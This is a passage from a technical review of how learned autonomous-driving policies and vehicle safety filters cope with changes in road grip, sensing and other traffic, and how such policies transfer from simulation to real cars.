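All twelve policies did worse at a friction of 0.18. Policies trained on varied roads did better on average, but the random seed made a larger difference than the training method. Zhu and colleagues warn that with only one policy per method, the ranking could have been in any order. The policies in the last two rows also had more training in total. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that compares several candidate speeds and positions before each decision. It passed every vehicle on the normal road and 81 per cent at a friction of 0.18, though on only 32 scenes.

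The percentages overstate how many vehicles failed through their own driving. When one vehicle overturns, the simulator restarts the scene and counts every vehicle that has not yet crossed the line as a failure. This is the main reason the pass rate in the dry lane fell from 82–88 per cent to 28–62 per cent at a friction of 0.18. Collisions there rose only from about 1 per cent to 3–6 per cent.

Including the slippery patch in the preview did not make the policies slow down for it. Their speed 20 metres before the patch differed by −0.2 to +1.3 m/s from their speed in the same scenes on a normal road. The policies with a preview did slow down before an 8 per cent descent, by 1.0 to 2.4 m/s. The network had therefore learned to use the slope in the preview but not the friction, so adding friction to the input does not guarantee that a policy will respond to it in time.

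Slopes had much less effect than grip. For seven of the twelve policies, slopes from 4 per cent uphill to 8 per cent downhill changed the pass rate by at most about 1 percentage point. This fits the physics, since an 8 per cent descent reduces full braking by about 8 per cent, while a friction coefficient of 0.25 reduces it by 74 per cent.

Gentle driving may not reveal a loss of grip. In another test, a vehicle at 17 m/s corrected a sideways offset of 0.6 metres, which required a sideways acceleration of only about 0.95 m/s². Its path was the same at every friction level from 1.0 down to 0.12, but at 0.05 it left its lane. The change is less abrupt with real tyres than in this tyre model, but a policy can still drive normally on a slippery road until the first manoeuvre that needs the missing grip.

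### The wrong tyres without a learned policy

The problem can also arise without reinforcement learning. *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee, 2026) studies a controller that optimises on the vehicle and has neither a trained policy nor an explicit model. It looks for a weighted combination of recorded drives that matches the car's recent motion, and predicts that the car will continue as that combination did.

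A simulation study compared predictions over one second, using drives recorded at friction coefficients of 0.5 and 1.1. With data from the same surface, the median position error was 12.7 centimetres at low friction and 23.6 at high friction. Data from the other surface raised the errors to 42.5 and 51.7 centimetres. Combining both sets of data gave errors of 18.8 and 24.6 centimetres, even though the controller had no information about which surface it was on.

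The next tests used cars at one-eighteenth scale, with plain rubber tyres and with the same tyres covered in a smooth, slippery film. On the film-covered tyres, a car using data from the plain tyres assumed too much grip, so its median distance from the racing line doubled from 1.5 to 3.0 centimetres. On the plain tyres, a car using data from the film-covered ones assumed too little grip, so its laps took 5 per cent longer, although its median distance from the line fell from 1.1 to 0.7 centimetres.

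A controller can also follow its path closely because its errors partly cancel. On the low-friction part of the simulated track, data from the wrong surface gave the worst predictions but the smallest distance from the racing line. The controller tended to cut two sharp corners. With the wrong data, it predicted that the car would move further inside than it really did, so it steered in less, which partly offset the corner cutting. An engineer who measured only the distance from the line would have preferred the wrong data.

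### Changes in sensing

The theory of feasible regions assumes that the computer has the exact state. If errors in the measured gap and speed stay within known bounds, engineers can add a margin, as they do for model errors. With errors of up to 1 metre and 0.5 m/s, the dry-road condition for the measured gap d and speed v becomes

d ≥ (v + 0.5)²/20 + 1,

or 22 metres at 20 m/s. The bound can fail if rain or dirt makes the sensor less accurate than it was in calibration. And no margin covers an obstacle that the sensors miss completely. The input then describes an empty road, and the policy correctly drives on for the state it receives.

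Sensing also limits how well a policy can respond to the road surface. Zhu and colleagues used an error-free preview of friction in their tests, but a real car would have to estimate the friction ahead of it.

### When other drivers do not behave as predicted

A prediction that other vehicles keep their current speed can be accurate at every moment and still lead to a crash. Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s, 10 metres apart, and both can brake at 10 m/s². If the car in front kept its speed w, the car behind would need a gap of (v − w)²/20 metres to slow from its speed v to w without a collision, which is zero when the speeds are equal.

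1. The car in front brakes fully. The policy in the car behind measures the new speed at each step, but always predicts that the braking has just ended.
2. After one second, the gap is 5 metres and the car in front is down to 10 m/s. The formula now requires 5 metres, so the policy brakes fully at the last moment it considers safe.
3. Both cars now slow at the same rate, so the gap keeps closing at 10 m/s. Half a second later they collide, one at 15 m/s and the other at 5.

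The car behind could have stopped in time if it had braked within the first half second. The failed assumption is again in the dynamics model, which has to include how other people drive if a guarantee is to hold in traffic. Integrated Decision and Control trains its policy on a constant-speed prediction of this kind, although the prediction covers only 2.5 seconds.

Drivers also react to the automated car. They may yield when it edges forward, or speed up to close the gap it is about to enter. If the predicted motion of other vehicles does not depend on the car's own actions, the policy cannot learn about either response in training.

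Simulators represent these reactions in different ways. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes two options in the nuPlan benchmark, which recreates recorded traffic. In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In reactive traffic, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a driver's acceleration from the speed and distance of the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists never react, because the developers found them too hard to model.

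*CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained to imitate human drivers score 85 to 90 out of 100 in log replay, the kind of traffic they trained on, but have difficulty adapting to reactive traffic. The paper's own planner, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 91.3 in log replay and 90.6 in reactive traffic. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored above 92 in both.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) imitates human drivers poorly. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that IDM vehicles often fail to cooperate in complex places such as junctions, which leads to unsafe encounters unlike natural human driving. The benchmark replaces them with drivers learned from data, which behave more realistically and with more variety. *Driving is a Game* (2025) found that IDM vehicles match constant-speed predictions much more closely than they match the predictions of a model trained on human driving. A planner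 that assumes constant speed can therefore look safer in a simulator that uses IDM vehicles than it would among human drivers.

Some researchers still choose to test in log replay, where the other traffic is recorded. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calls reactive traffic essential for training but tests in log replay so that errors in the simulated drivers do not affect the result. Such a test does not show what happens when other drivers respond to the car.

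### States the policy itself steers into

The policy can reach unfamiliar states even when the car, the road and the traffic match the training conditions. A small steering error moves the car off its usual path, where the network is less accurate, and the next error may be larger. This breaks the assumption that training or testing covered the states in which the policy must act.

The other kinds of change often cause this one too. On the dry road, a policy that brakes from 20 metres away slows the car to 7.7 m/s by the time the gap is 3 metres. On the slippery road, the car brakes from 25 metres away but is still travelling at 13.4 m/s at that gap. Training may never have included this combination of speed and gap, so the network is not guaranteed to keep braking fully. The 12 m/s impact speed in the first example is therefore the best case.

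Beerwerth and colleagues found a similar limitation when they moved their controller to the simulated Nürburgring racetrack. It completed the laps with a speed limit of 20 m/s, the same as on the original track. Without the speed limit, 68 per cent of the planned speeds were higher than any in the recorded data, and the controller failed.

Designers can reduce the problem by starting training runs in difficult states. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) randomly shifts a car's starting position and heading, so training also covers recovery from a bad approach.

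### Domain randomisation

The main remedy before deployment is domain randomisation. At the start of each training run, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as mass, grip and delay, and the same policy has to drive with all of them. If ξ stands for these values, training looks for the policy that minimises

E[cost(π, ξ)], subject to E[violations(π, ξ)] ≤ D,

where both averages also run over ξ. Designers can randomise more than fixed parameters. The drifting policy, for example, also trained with disturbances to the tyre forces that persist from one step to the next, so they do not average out as quickly as independent noise.

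Training on varied roads can help a great deal within the range of conditions it covers. Zhu and colleagues ran a separate test on roads with a slippery band at a friction of 0.25. Policies trained on normal roads left their route or had a serious failure, such as overturning, in 8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2.5 per cent for policies trained on varied roads. The varied training roads included this friction level, but the test scenes were new.

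#### The cost in caution

Suppose training samples the available deceleration uniformly between 5 and 10 m/s², and the policy receives only the gap and the speed. To stop in time on every road from 20 m/s, the policy has to start braking 40 metres from the obstacle. On a dry road, braking that early delays the car by 2 seconds instead of 1.

Training with randomisation does not always noticeably reduce performance. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports roughly equal performance in simulation with and without it, and the policies trained without it were slightly slower. But some of the policies that Zhu and colleagues trained on varied roads collided more often on normal roads than the policies they started from.

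Designers can reduce the caution by including the current conditions in the policy's input. *SHRED* (2026) scales the response of simulated vehicles to their controls by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5 and gives the policy these factors as input. If the braking policy received the grip as input, it could brake from 40 metres on the slippery road and 20 on the dry one.

On a real road, the policy would have to infer the grip from the car's recent motion. This is difficult for the braking car, because coasting towards an obstacle puts almost no load on the tyres and looks the same on ice as on dry asphalt. The difference shows only when the car brakes, and if the gap is already less than 40 metres, that may be too late. Beerwerth and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with the combined data, where their largest errors came at the start of manoeuvres and just after the surface changed,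 before the recent motion reflected the new grip.

#### Why an average limit is not enough

In the formula above, the limit on violations is also an average, so a policy can meet it by failing every time on a few roads. Suppose D allows a collision in 10 per cent of approaches. The braking policy can then wait until the gap is 36.4 metres, from which the car can stop if the road allows at least 5.5 m/s². It crashes on every road with less grip than that and on no others. Meeting the limit therefore does little to protect the owner of a car in a town that is icy all winter.

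As and colleagues show that an error shared by all the simulators can also break the constraint, however small it is. In their example, the policy chooses between two actions, and the one with the higher reward is more likely to lead to a costly state. Suppose the limit on this probability is 55 per cent. In every simulator, the riskier action leads there 55 per cent of the time and the safer one 50 per cent. Both meet the limit, so training chooses the riskier one for its higher reward. In reality, both probabilities are 5 percentage points higher, so the chosen action violates the limit at 60 per cent, while the safer one would have met it at exactly 55 per cent. Drawing more simulators doesn't help, because they all have the same error.

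The same thing happened in their trials with a remote-controlled race car. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation met its cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the real car. It also tended to overshoot its target, so it earned less reward than the more cautious policy with the extra cost for uncertainty.

#### What lies outside the range

Randomisation covers only the values the designers thought to include. *CycleRL* (2026), which trains a policy to balance a riderless bicycle, draws the tyre friction coefficient from the range 0.5 to 1.2. This range covers most wet and dry roads but not ice, where the coefficient can be around 0.1 and the car in the example would need about 200 metres to stop.

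Even the stated range of friction values can misrepresent the conditions a policy was trained on. The trail-racing paper points out a flaw in a standard way of drawing two friction values, one for tyres that grip and one for tyres that slide. The sliding value may not exceed the gripping value, so the program lowers it to match whenever it does. If both values come from the same range, they end up equal in about half of all draws, and the policy trains far too often with tyres that lose no grip when they slide. The paper instead draws the sliding value first, then draws the gripping value from the part of the range above it.

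*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2025) tested driving policies on cars outside the training range in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, dimensions and drive were, trained on the most typical 80 per cent, and tested on the rest. They compared a policy that received only the current state, one that also inferred the car's properties from the last 50 steps, and one that received the true properties directly. The table shows the share of cars that completed a lap.

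| | Current state only | Infers the car's properties | Receives the true properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley, typical cars | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Grand Valley, unusual cars | 95.2% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| Nürburgring, typical cars | 95.9% | 95.9% | 99.3% |
| Nürburgring, unusual cars | 81.9% | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Rallycross, typical cars | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rallycross, unusual cars | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |

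The policy that received the cars' true properties performed at least as well as the others on typical cars, but it performed worst on unusual cars on two of the three tracks. This is probably because its network had to respond to input values that did not occur in training. Accurate information about a change is therefore not enough if training never included a change that large.

A second experiment was more encouraging. Grooten and colleagues varied a single car's power and mass by up to 25 per cent in training and up to 50 per cent in testing. The policy that inferred the car's properties completed laps in all but one of the settings. Another method that infers them had most difficulty when the car was both light and powerful. Extreme combinations like this are also rare within a training range. If six quantities vary independently, only one run in a million has all six in their worst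 tenth.

Varying a simulator's parameters cannot prepare a policy for an effect that the simulator leaves out. In the simulator that Zhu and colleagues used, a tyre that starts to slide keeps its full grip, whereas a real tyre usually loses some of it. Even if they drew every parameter of their model at random, the policy would never encounter that loss in training.

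## What can a safety filter on the vehicle restore?

A safety filter runs on the vehicle, unlike domain randomisation, which changes the training. It leaves the trained policy unchanged, but checks each of its commands against the current measurements and changes only those that fail a safety test.

At each time step, the vehicle's computer does the following:

1. It evaluates the policy to get a proposed command.
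2. It uses a dynamics model to predict what will happen if the car applies that command.
3. If the prediction passes the safety test, the car applies the command unchanged.
4. If not, the filter substitutes either the nearest command that passes or the command of a fallback controller, such as full braking.

A fallback controller is simpler, but it can make the car jump from the policy's command to full braking in a single step (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026, *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*). Finding the nearest safe command avoids this jump but requires the vehicle to solve a small optimisation problem.

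### The shield in Integrated Decision and Control

Guan and colleagues use the nearest-command method and call their filter a safety shield. If u* is the policy's command in state s, the car applies

u = u* if u* is in U(s), and otherwise the u in U(s) that minimises ‖u − u*‖²,

where U(s) = { u : gₑ(sᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, 5 and every constraint e }.

Here sᵢ is the state predicted i steps ahead, and gₑ is negative when the car breaks constraint e. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the shield's predictions extend half a second ahead.

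The paper calls this a quadratic programme, which means minimising a squared distance subject to linear constraints. Staying outside a circle around another vehicle is not a linear constraint, so a quadratic programming solver would need an approximation, such as a straight line touching the circle. The formula also does not specify which commands the car applies after the first step, or what happens if no command passes.

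In one simulated left turn, the shield intervened while the car was slowing for oncoming traffic. Guan and colleagues report no runs with the shield switched off, so it is unclear how many of their 100 collision-free crossings depended on it.

### What half a second misses

A look-ahead of 0.5 seconds has the same weakness as a short MPC horizon. Suppose the policy of the braking car never brakes, and the filter checks each command by holding it for 0.5 seconds. At speed v, the car covers 0.5v metres in that time, so the filter intervenes when the gap has shrunk to 0.5v. Full braking at a deceleration of a takes v²/(2a) metres, so the car stops in time only if

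v²/(2a) ≤ 0.5v, which means v ≤ a (in metres and seconds).

The filter can therefore be enough to prevent a collision only up to 10 m/s on a dry road and 5 m/s on a road with half the grip. At 20 m/s, it intervenes 10 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s on the dry road and 17 m/s on the slippery one.

These limits assume that the filter brakes fully as soon as it intervenes. If the filter instead always applies the mildest braking that passes the half-second check, the limits fall to about 7.8 and 3.9 m/s.

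This calculation is an illustration, not a test of Integrated Decision and Control, whose policy has itself learned to avoid obstacles over 2.5 seconds. But a short look-ahead has also caused problems in practice. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) adds a short-horizon filter to a learned steering policy for electric vehicles. The filter barely changed the tracking error in 30 ordinary tests (0.386 metres with it, 0.387 without). When the car started up to 4.2 metres from its path, the filter intervened often but did not always keep the car within the permitted corridor.

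### Filters that account for stopping distance

A filter can look only one step ahead if its safety test already accounts for the distance the car needs to stop. A control barrier function does this. For the braking car with B = −d + 0.05v², the filter solves

minimise (a − a_policy)², subject to B(x′) ≤ 0.9 B(x) and 0 ≤ a ≤ 10,

where a is now the braking command and x′ the next state. At 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, B may rise from −10 to at most −9. If the policy proposes coasting, the gap will be 28 metres after one step, and the car must have slowed to 19.5 m/s to meet the condition. The filter therefore brakes at 5.1 m/s². If the policy had proposed 6 m/s², the filter would have left the command alone.

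Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives a looser constraint, so filters based on it intervene later. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) used a learned reachability function for a simulated car with more than 40 sensor inputs. The filter greatly reduced violations during training but had no formal guarantee. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* also reports a test on a real car with a human driver. The filter slowed the car before a bend that the driver was steering into badly, and the car stayed on the track. In a simulation of the driver's unfiltered commands, the car left the track.

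A third type of filter simulates a backup plan. It predicts the result of applying the proposed command for one step and then braking fully until the car stops. In the stepped model, a car at 20 m/s needs 21 metres to stop and covers 2 metres per step, so the filter lets it coast if the gap is at least 23 metres. Once a command passes, the filter can use the braking it has just simulated at the next step, so it never runs out of safe commands as long as the model is right. This property is called recursive feasibility. The simulation must run until the car is stationary, which takes 2 seconds from 20 m/s on the dry road and 4 seconds with half the grip.

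Xu and colleagues built a filter of this type for groups of connected cars. In simulations on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, it prevented all collisions, even with policies that were unsafe without it. The other filters either allowed collisions, lost their guarantee or resorted to full braking far more often. Compared with recorded traffic of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout, the filtered policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14 per cent shorter than the human drivers'. However, the proof assumes that every car cooperates and broadcasts its state and route without delay, so it does not apply to a street shared with human drivers.

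### When no command passes

A one-step filter can leave no permitted command even when the car is still able to stop. At 5 m/s, the car needs 1.5 metres to stop. With a gap of 1.55 metres, it is so close to the edge of the safe region that even full braking fails the barrier condition. The optimisation then has no solution, so the designers need to decide in advance what the car will do in this situation.

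When a safety filter finds no permitted command, passing on the unfiltered one is a bad choice. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, did this in drone simulations where the unfiltered controller flew straight towards the goal regardless of obstacles. They compared their filter with three others that also adapt to changing conditions. Theirs had no collisions, and every collision under the other three happened after the filter had found no permitted command and the drone had applied the unfiltered one.

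In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024), when the filter finds no new plan, it continues with the last plan that passed. That plan still leads to a safe region if the model was right. In most of the simulated tasks, the filter failed to find a new plan in at most 2 per cent of time steps, but with a two-jointed robot arm this figure reached about 39 per cent in the worst case. If the failures last as long as the plan, the plan runs out, and the filter then penalises constraint violations instead of ruling them out.

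### A filter can share the policy's error

A filter can correct mistakes that come from imperfect training, such as a network that brakes too late in a rare state, but not a mistake in the dynamics model if it uses the same model. Suppose the backup filter assumes a dry road and the real road has half the grip. At 20 m/s, the filter starts full braking 21 to 23 metres from an obstacle, as designed, and the car hits it at 13 to 14 m/s.

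Gronauer and colleagues try to detect model errors with an ensemble of five learned models. Each network predicts a range of possible states around the planned path, and a plan passes only if every network's range satisfies the constraints and ends in the safe region. The filter becomes stricter when their predictions differ. But the policy trains on the same ensemble, so an error common to all five networks affects both the policy and the filter. If all five wrongly predict that the car can brake at 12 m/s², as in the earlier example, the filter allows the command.

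The safety argument depends on the ensemble's predictions capturing the real motion, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption. Their filter led to significantly fewer violations than other learning methods in four simulated tasks, none of which involved a road vehicle. Adding a physics model with parameters 20 per cent off reduced violations by roughly another factor of ten. So a second source of information can help even if it is inaccurate, provided its errors differ from the ensemble's.

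### A full-size car and a driver trying to leave the track

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu et al., 2026) makes grip an input to the filter, so engineers do not need a separate filter for each road surface. A neural network estimates the smallest distance between the car and the edge of its corridor over the next 12 seconds, assuming the best possible driving and the worst disturbance within set limits. Its inputs include the car's motion, the corridor's boundaries over the next 254 metres, and the friction coefficient.

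At each step, the filter generates 129 candidate commands, including the driver's command, random variations, the most extreme commands available and a learned recovery action. The filter predicts the next state for each command and keeps those for which the estimated distance stays positive and does not shrink too fast. The car applies the remaining command nearest to the driver's, or the recovery action if none remain.

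The team tested the filter on a full-size electric car on a dry test area with a measured friction coefficient of 0.92. They instructed a professional driver to drive the car out of a corridor 6.8 metres wide. The car reached 20.8 m/s and accelerations of about 1 g, close to the limit of its grip, and did not violate the constraint in any session. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time. Near the edge, it often steered in the opposite direction to the driver.

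However, the constraint applies only to the car's centre of gravity, so a car 1.8 metres wide could satisfy the constraint with its outer wheels almost a metre outside the corridor.

#### With the wrong grip value

The filter does not measure the grip, so engineers or an estimator have to supply it. In simulation, Sahin and colleagues gave the filter correct and incorrect grip values, with 30 runs per combination. Without a filter, the controller's proposed commands took the vehicle out of the corridor in every run.

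| Actual friction | Value given to the filter | Runs that left the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

Friction errors of up to about 0.10 caused no violations, while errors of 0.30 at a friction of 0.92 caused them in roughly 90 per cent of runs. Overestimating grip was most dangerous when grip was low. For example, a car at 20 m/s needs about 22 metres to stop at a friction of 0.92 and 28 metres at 0.72, so mistaking 0.72 for 0.92 would underestimate the stopping distance by about 6 metres.

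Underestimating the grip also caused violations. On a straight road, assuming too little grip only makes a car brake early. In a bend, however, the filter also controls the steering, and Sahin and colleagues suggest that commands suited to a slippery road can take a car with more grip out of its corridor. Always assuming low grip is therefore not a safe way to handle uncertainty about the road.

The team tried values of 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00 on the real car, which stayed within the corridor each time. But the largest error was 0.12, and the simulated failures began at 0.20. The team did not test the car on a wet or icy surface, where a wrong value would matter most.

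### Sudden ice

In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a car driving at 10 m/s towards a patch of black ice, where the friction coefficient drops from 1.0 to 0.25. There are one or two obstacles on the ice, and at least one of the three lanes is free. The controller that proposes the commands follows the lane and ignores obstacles.

The filter has four plans: brake, change lanes left, change lanes right, or continue. It simulates each plan for 3 seconds and discards those that lead to a collision. For each remaining plan, it calculates which commands would keep that plan available, and selects the plan with the largest set of such commands. The car then applies the command in this set nearest to the proposed one.

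| Plans available to the filter | Failures in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Braking only (four different filters) | 62–78% |
| Left lane change only (the same four) | 30–76% |
| Right lane change only (the same four) | 14–82% |
| All four plans, smallest change to the command | 34% |
| All four plans, largest set of commands | 0% |

An older filter with several backup manoeuvres also had no failures, but it took 494 milliseconds per step, during which the car travels almost 5 metres. The new filter took 6 milliseconds. Choosing the plan with the smallest immediate change worked poorly, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this rule often picks a plan that leaves the car few options later.

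The filter receives the new friction value only after the car enters the patch, but does not have to estimate it from the car's motion. The results therefore exclude the time needed to detect the ice. The simulated car also brakes only with its rear wheels, which puts filters that can only brake at a disadvantage.

Even with all four wheels braking, the car takes 4.1 seconds to stop from 10 m/s on this surface. A braking plan can therefore pass the 3-second check while the car is still moving when the 3 seconds end. Kim and colleagues distinguish such fallback plans from backup plans that end in a region where the car can stay safe forever, and only the backup plans support a guarantee without a time limit. If no plan passes, the car follows the one with the largest predicted margin, which may still end in a collision.

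### Finding out the grip in time

*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) reviews ways to estimate grip on the vehicle. Some methods measure factors that affect grip, or signs of it at the tyre such as tread deformation. Most infer grip by comparing the car's motion with a vehicle model, and a few train a neural network on signals such as vertical vibration.

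Methods that infer friction from the car's motion need the tyres to slip noticeably. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) compares several of them in simulation, using deliberately aggressive driving to produce the high slip they all rely on. The paper leaves open whether they would work in ordinary driving. A car driven carefully on a slippery road may therefore have no useful friction estimate until it brakes hard. By then it may be too late to stop, although the car may still have room to swerve.

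AL-Sunni and colleagues estimate tyre behaviour by comparing 10,000 tyre models in parallel. At every step, each model predicts the car's last movement, and the computer adds up each model's errors over a short window of recent steps. The controller then applies its safety condition using the model with the smallest total error.

A longer window averages out more sensor noise but keeps old data for longer after a change. The drone simulation used a window of five steps. The car controller updates 25 times per second, so a five-step window would take 0.2 seconds to fill with data from a new surface. A full-size car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres in that time.

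The method was tested on a one-tenth-scale race car, inside an MPC controller with a barrier constraint. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones, while the same controller with a fixed model crashed on both. The fixed model came from the rubber tyres, so its failure on those tyres suggests it was not very accurate to begin with. The tyres were changed only between runs, so the tests show that the method can identify different tyres, but not that it detects a change of surface in time.

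The proof requires that the bank contain a model that does not overestimate the real car's safety, that the filter keep this model, and that some command satisfy the resulting condition. On the race car, the controller kept only the best-fitting model, which may not be the one the proof requires. The filter can instead keep every model that fits almost as well as the best and choose a command that satisfies the condition for all of them. In the drone simulations, this raised the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres. While the braking car coasts, its motion fits every friction value equally well, so the filter would have to keep the icy-road models and brake early even on dry roads.

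*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (Liao and Yang, 2026) does not require an accurate grip estimate because it treats the difference between the modelled and measured motion statistically. Its guarantee limits the risk at each time step, not over a whole drive.

Designers can also make the filter more cautious without estimating anything. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) added a filter to a learned racing policy in simulation. The filter assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05, and they then lowered the simulated value to 0.6. They ran 60 laps per setting on each surface.

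| | Crashes, friction 1.05 | Crashes, friction 0.6 | Lap time, friction 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 60 | 23.6 s |
| Permissive filter | 0 | 10 | 30.4 s |
| Cautious filter | 0 | 0 | 31.4 s |
| Caution depends on the policy's confidence | 0 | 0 | 30.2 s |

When the filter's model was accurate, even the permissive version prevented every crash of a policy that otherwise crashed in three laps out of four. On the slippery track, the extra margin was enough, although no proof covered that case. The last version becomes more cautious when the policy's input looks unlike its training data, but this input contains no information about friction. The method worked because the unfamiliar sharp corners were also where the car needed the most grip. On a familiar bend with unexpected ice, the confidence score could stay high.

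### Is a filter easier to certify than a policy?

A filter's guarantee does not depend on the policy it corrects. If the filter's model and measurements are right, the car stays safe whether the commands come from a good policy, an untrained one or a driver trying to leave the track. Engineers can therefore retrain the policy without repeating the proof for the filter. A filter that simulates full braking also has few parts to check, mainly a braking model and the required clearances, whereas the policy in Integrated Decision and Control has roughly 77,000 weights.

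This advantage largely disappears when the filter is itself a large network. Sahin and colleagues trained one with 1,025 inputs, 25 times as many as the left-turn policy in Integrated Decision and Control. Most of its inputs describe the corridor. Sahin and colleagues call their learned safety function uncertified. Simple filters are easier to prove safe, but they tend to intervene earlier or rely on a single fallback that doesn't suit every situation. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, a delivery robot met hospital stretchers that filled a corridor and moved faster than it could. Stopping would have left the robot in their way, so it had to move into a side room.

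Unless the filter has its own sensors, it also depends on the same measurements as the policy, so it cannot react to a cyclist that the car fails to detect. Studies of filters mostly do not address this problem. Sahin and colleagues used precise satellite positioning and a known corridor, while Kim and colleagues assume that the perception system already accounts for its own errors.

Filtering can also take the policy into unfamiliar states. Suppose the braking policy learned to drive at 20 m/s until the gap is 20 metres. A cautious filter slows the car much earlier, so the car may be travelling at 12 m/s with a gap of 25 metres, a combination that never came up in training. The policy might accelerate back towards 20 m/s, and the filter would brake again. The car stays safe if the filter is valid, but it may drive jerkily or make no progress.

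A filter corrects unsafe commands without changing the policy, so the policy keeps producing them. Xu and colleagues therefore include the filter's safety test in the reward during training, and keep the filter active when they train the policy further on new maps. The policy then trains in the states that the filter leads to, and learns to need fewer corrections.

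## How have these policies done on real vehicles, and does further training there help?

A safety filter helps little if the real car responds differently from the model to almost every command. Some engineers keep the trained policy and add a conventional controller that makes the real car move like the modelled one. Others continue training on the vehicle, which can correct the model but also changes the policy they had already tested.

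### Following a virtual car

In its nine-run road test, Integrated Decision and Control sent its commands to the car itself. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, send them to a virtual car instead and make the real one follow it. The computer starts the virtual car at the real car's position, then repeats three steps every 0.1 seconds:

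1. The network chooses an acceleration and a steering rate for the virtual car.
2. A kinematic bicycle model moves the virtual car.
3. One controller steers the real car along the virtual car's path, and another sets its acceleration to the virtual car's acceleration + 1.5 × the position error + 1.0 × the speed error.

The real car tracks a point one time step behind the virtual one. If it is 20 centimetres short of that point and 0.1 m/s too slow, it accelerates by an extra 0.4 m/s². If the real car falls too far behind, the virtual car pauses for a step, and if the real car overtakes it, the virtual car moves two steps at once.

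The team drove 1.9 kilometres on a closed, paved test area at up to 11 m/s. The real car's sideways distance from the virtual car's path averaged 2.9 centimetres and never exceeded 18.5. The error along the path averaged 6.8 centimetres and peaked at 50 as the car pulled away from a stop. The original policy was trained with a model-free algorithm, so the test is only a comparison for model-based training, but the method doesn't depend on how the policy was trained.

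One drive on a paved track cannot establish Steinecker and colleagues' claim that the approach is robust to changes in tyres, friction and weather. The policy could also accelerate or brake at no more than 2 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of only about 0.2. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the virtual car would stop from 11 m/s in about 30 metres, while the real one would need about 60. Moving the virtual car forward keeps the two together but does not shorten the real car's stopping distance. Steinecker and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment may fail when the two cars move very differently, as in a drift, and suggest restarting it if the sideways error becomes too large.

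### One policy on two vehicles

In *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026), the same group then drove two vehicles with a single policy. They trained it with another model-free algorithm on 3,800 artificial maps, whose cells are drivable, semi-drivable (such as tall grass) or non-drivable. On the vehicle, a perception network turns camera images and laser measurements into the same kind of map. The real vehicle again follows a virtual one.

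The vehicles weigh 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, and the policy trained only with the lighter one's wheelbase. Each attempted three laps of a 3-kilometre track with hairpin bends, stationary obstacles and stretches of grass. The lighter vehicle completed them in dry daylight. The heavier one drove on a rainy evening and stopped on its third lap, in front of a gap it had passed through on the second. Its perception network now showed the gap as too narrow, most likely because of the rain and fading light. This error was safe, but mistaking an obstacle for open ground could have caused a collision. Nobody had to intervene in the 17.3 kilometres the two vehicles covered.

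To find out how much of the difference between the vehicles came from perception, the team drove both around a simpler track without obstacles. When each used its own perception, their paths were 12.4 centimetres apart on average and their speeds differed by 0.32 m/s. When both were given identical maps, the differences fell to 7.8 centimetres and 0.15 m/s. Perception accounted for about half the difference in speed, even though one vehicle was 700 kilograms heavier.

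The alignment was essential. When the team sent the policy's commands directly to the heavier vehicle, the vehicle sometimes oscillated and reacted late. At the first bend, it drove towards an obstacle and stopped in front of it. Steinecker and colleagues attribute such behaviour to delays, friction and other effects missing from the bicycle model.

The policy also drove below its target speed. On the fastest stretch, the target was 40 km/h, but neither vehicle exceeded 33.6 km/h. Steinecker and colleagues think this is because the map extends at most 30 metres ahead. Under the limits on braking and on how quickly it can increase, stopping takes 28 metres from 35 km/h and 36 metres from 40 km/h. If their explanation is right, the policy learned to drive slowly enough to stop within the mapped distance, which is the condition for staying in the feasible region when an obstacle may appear at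 the edge of the map.

### A policy trained in a learned simulator

Openpilot is a driver-assistance system that owners can add to their cars. Its developer, comma.ai, trained the driving policy in *openpilot 0.11* (2026) entirely in a learned simulator and released it to customers. The company believes it is the first to do this with any robot.

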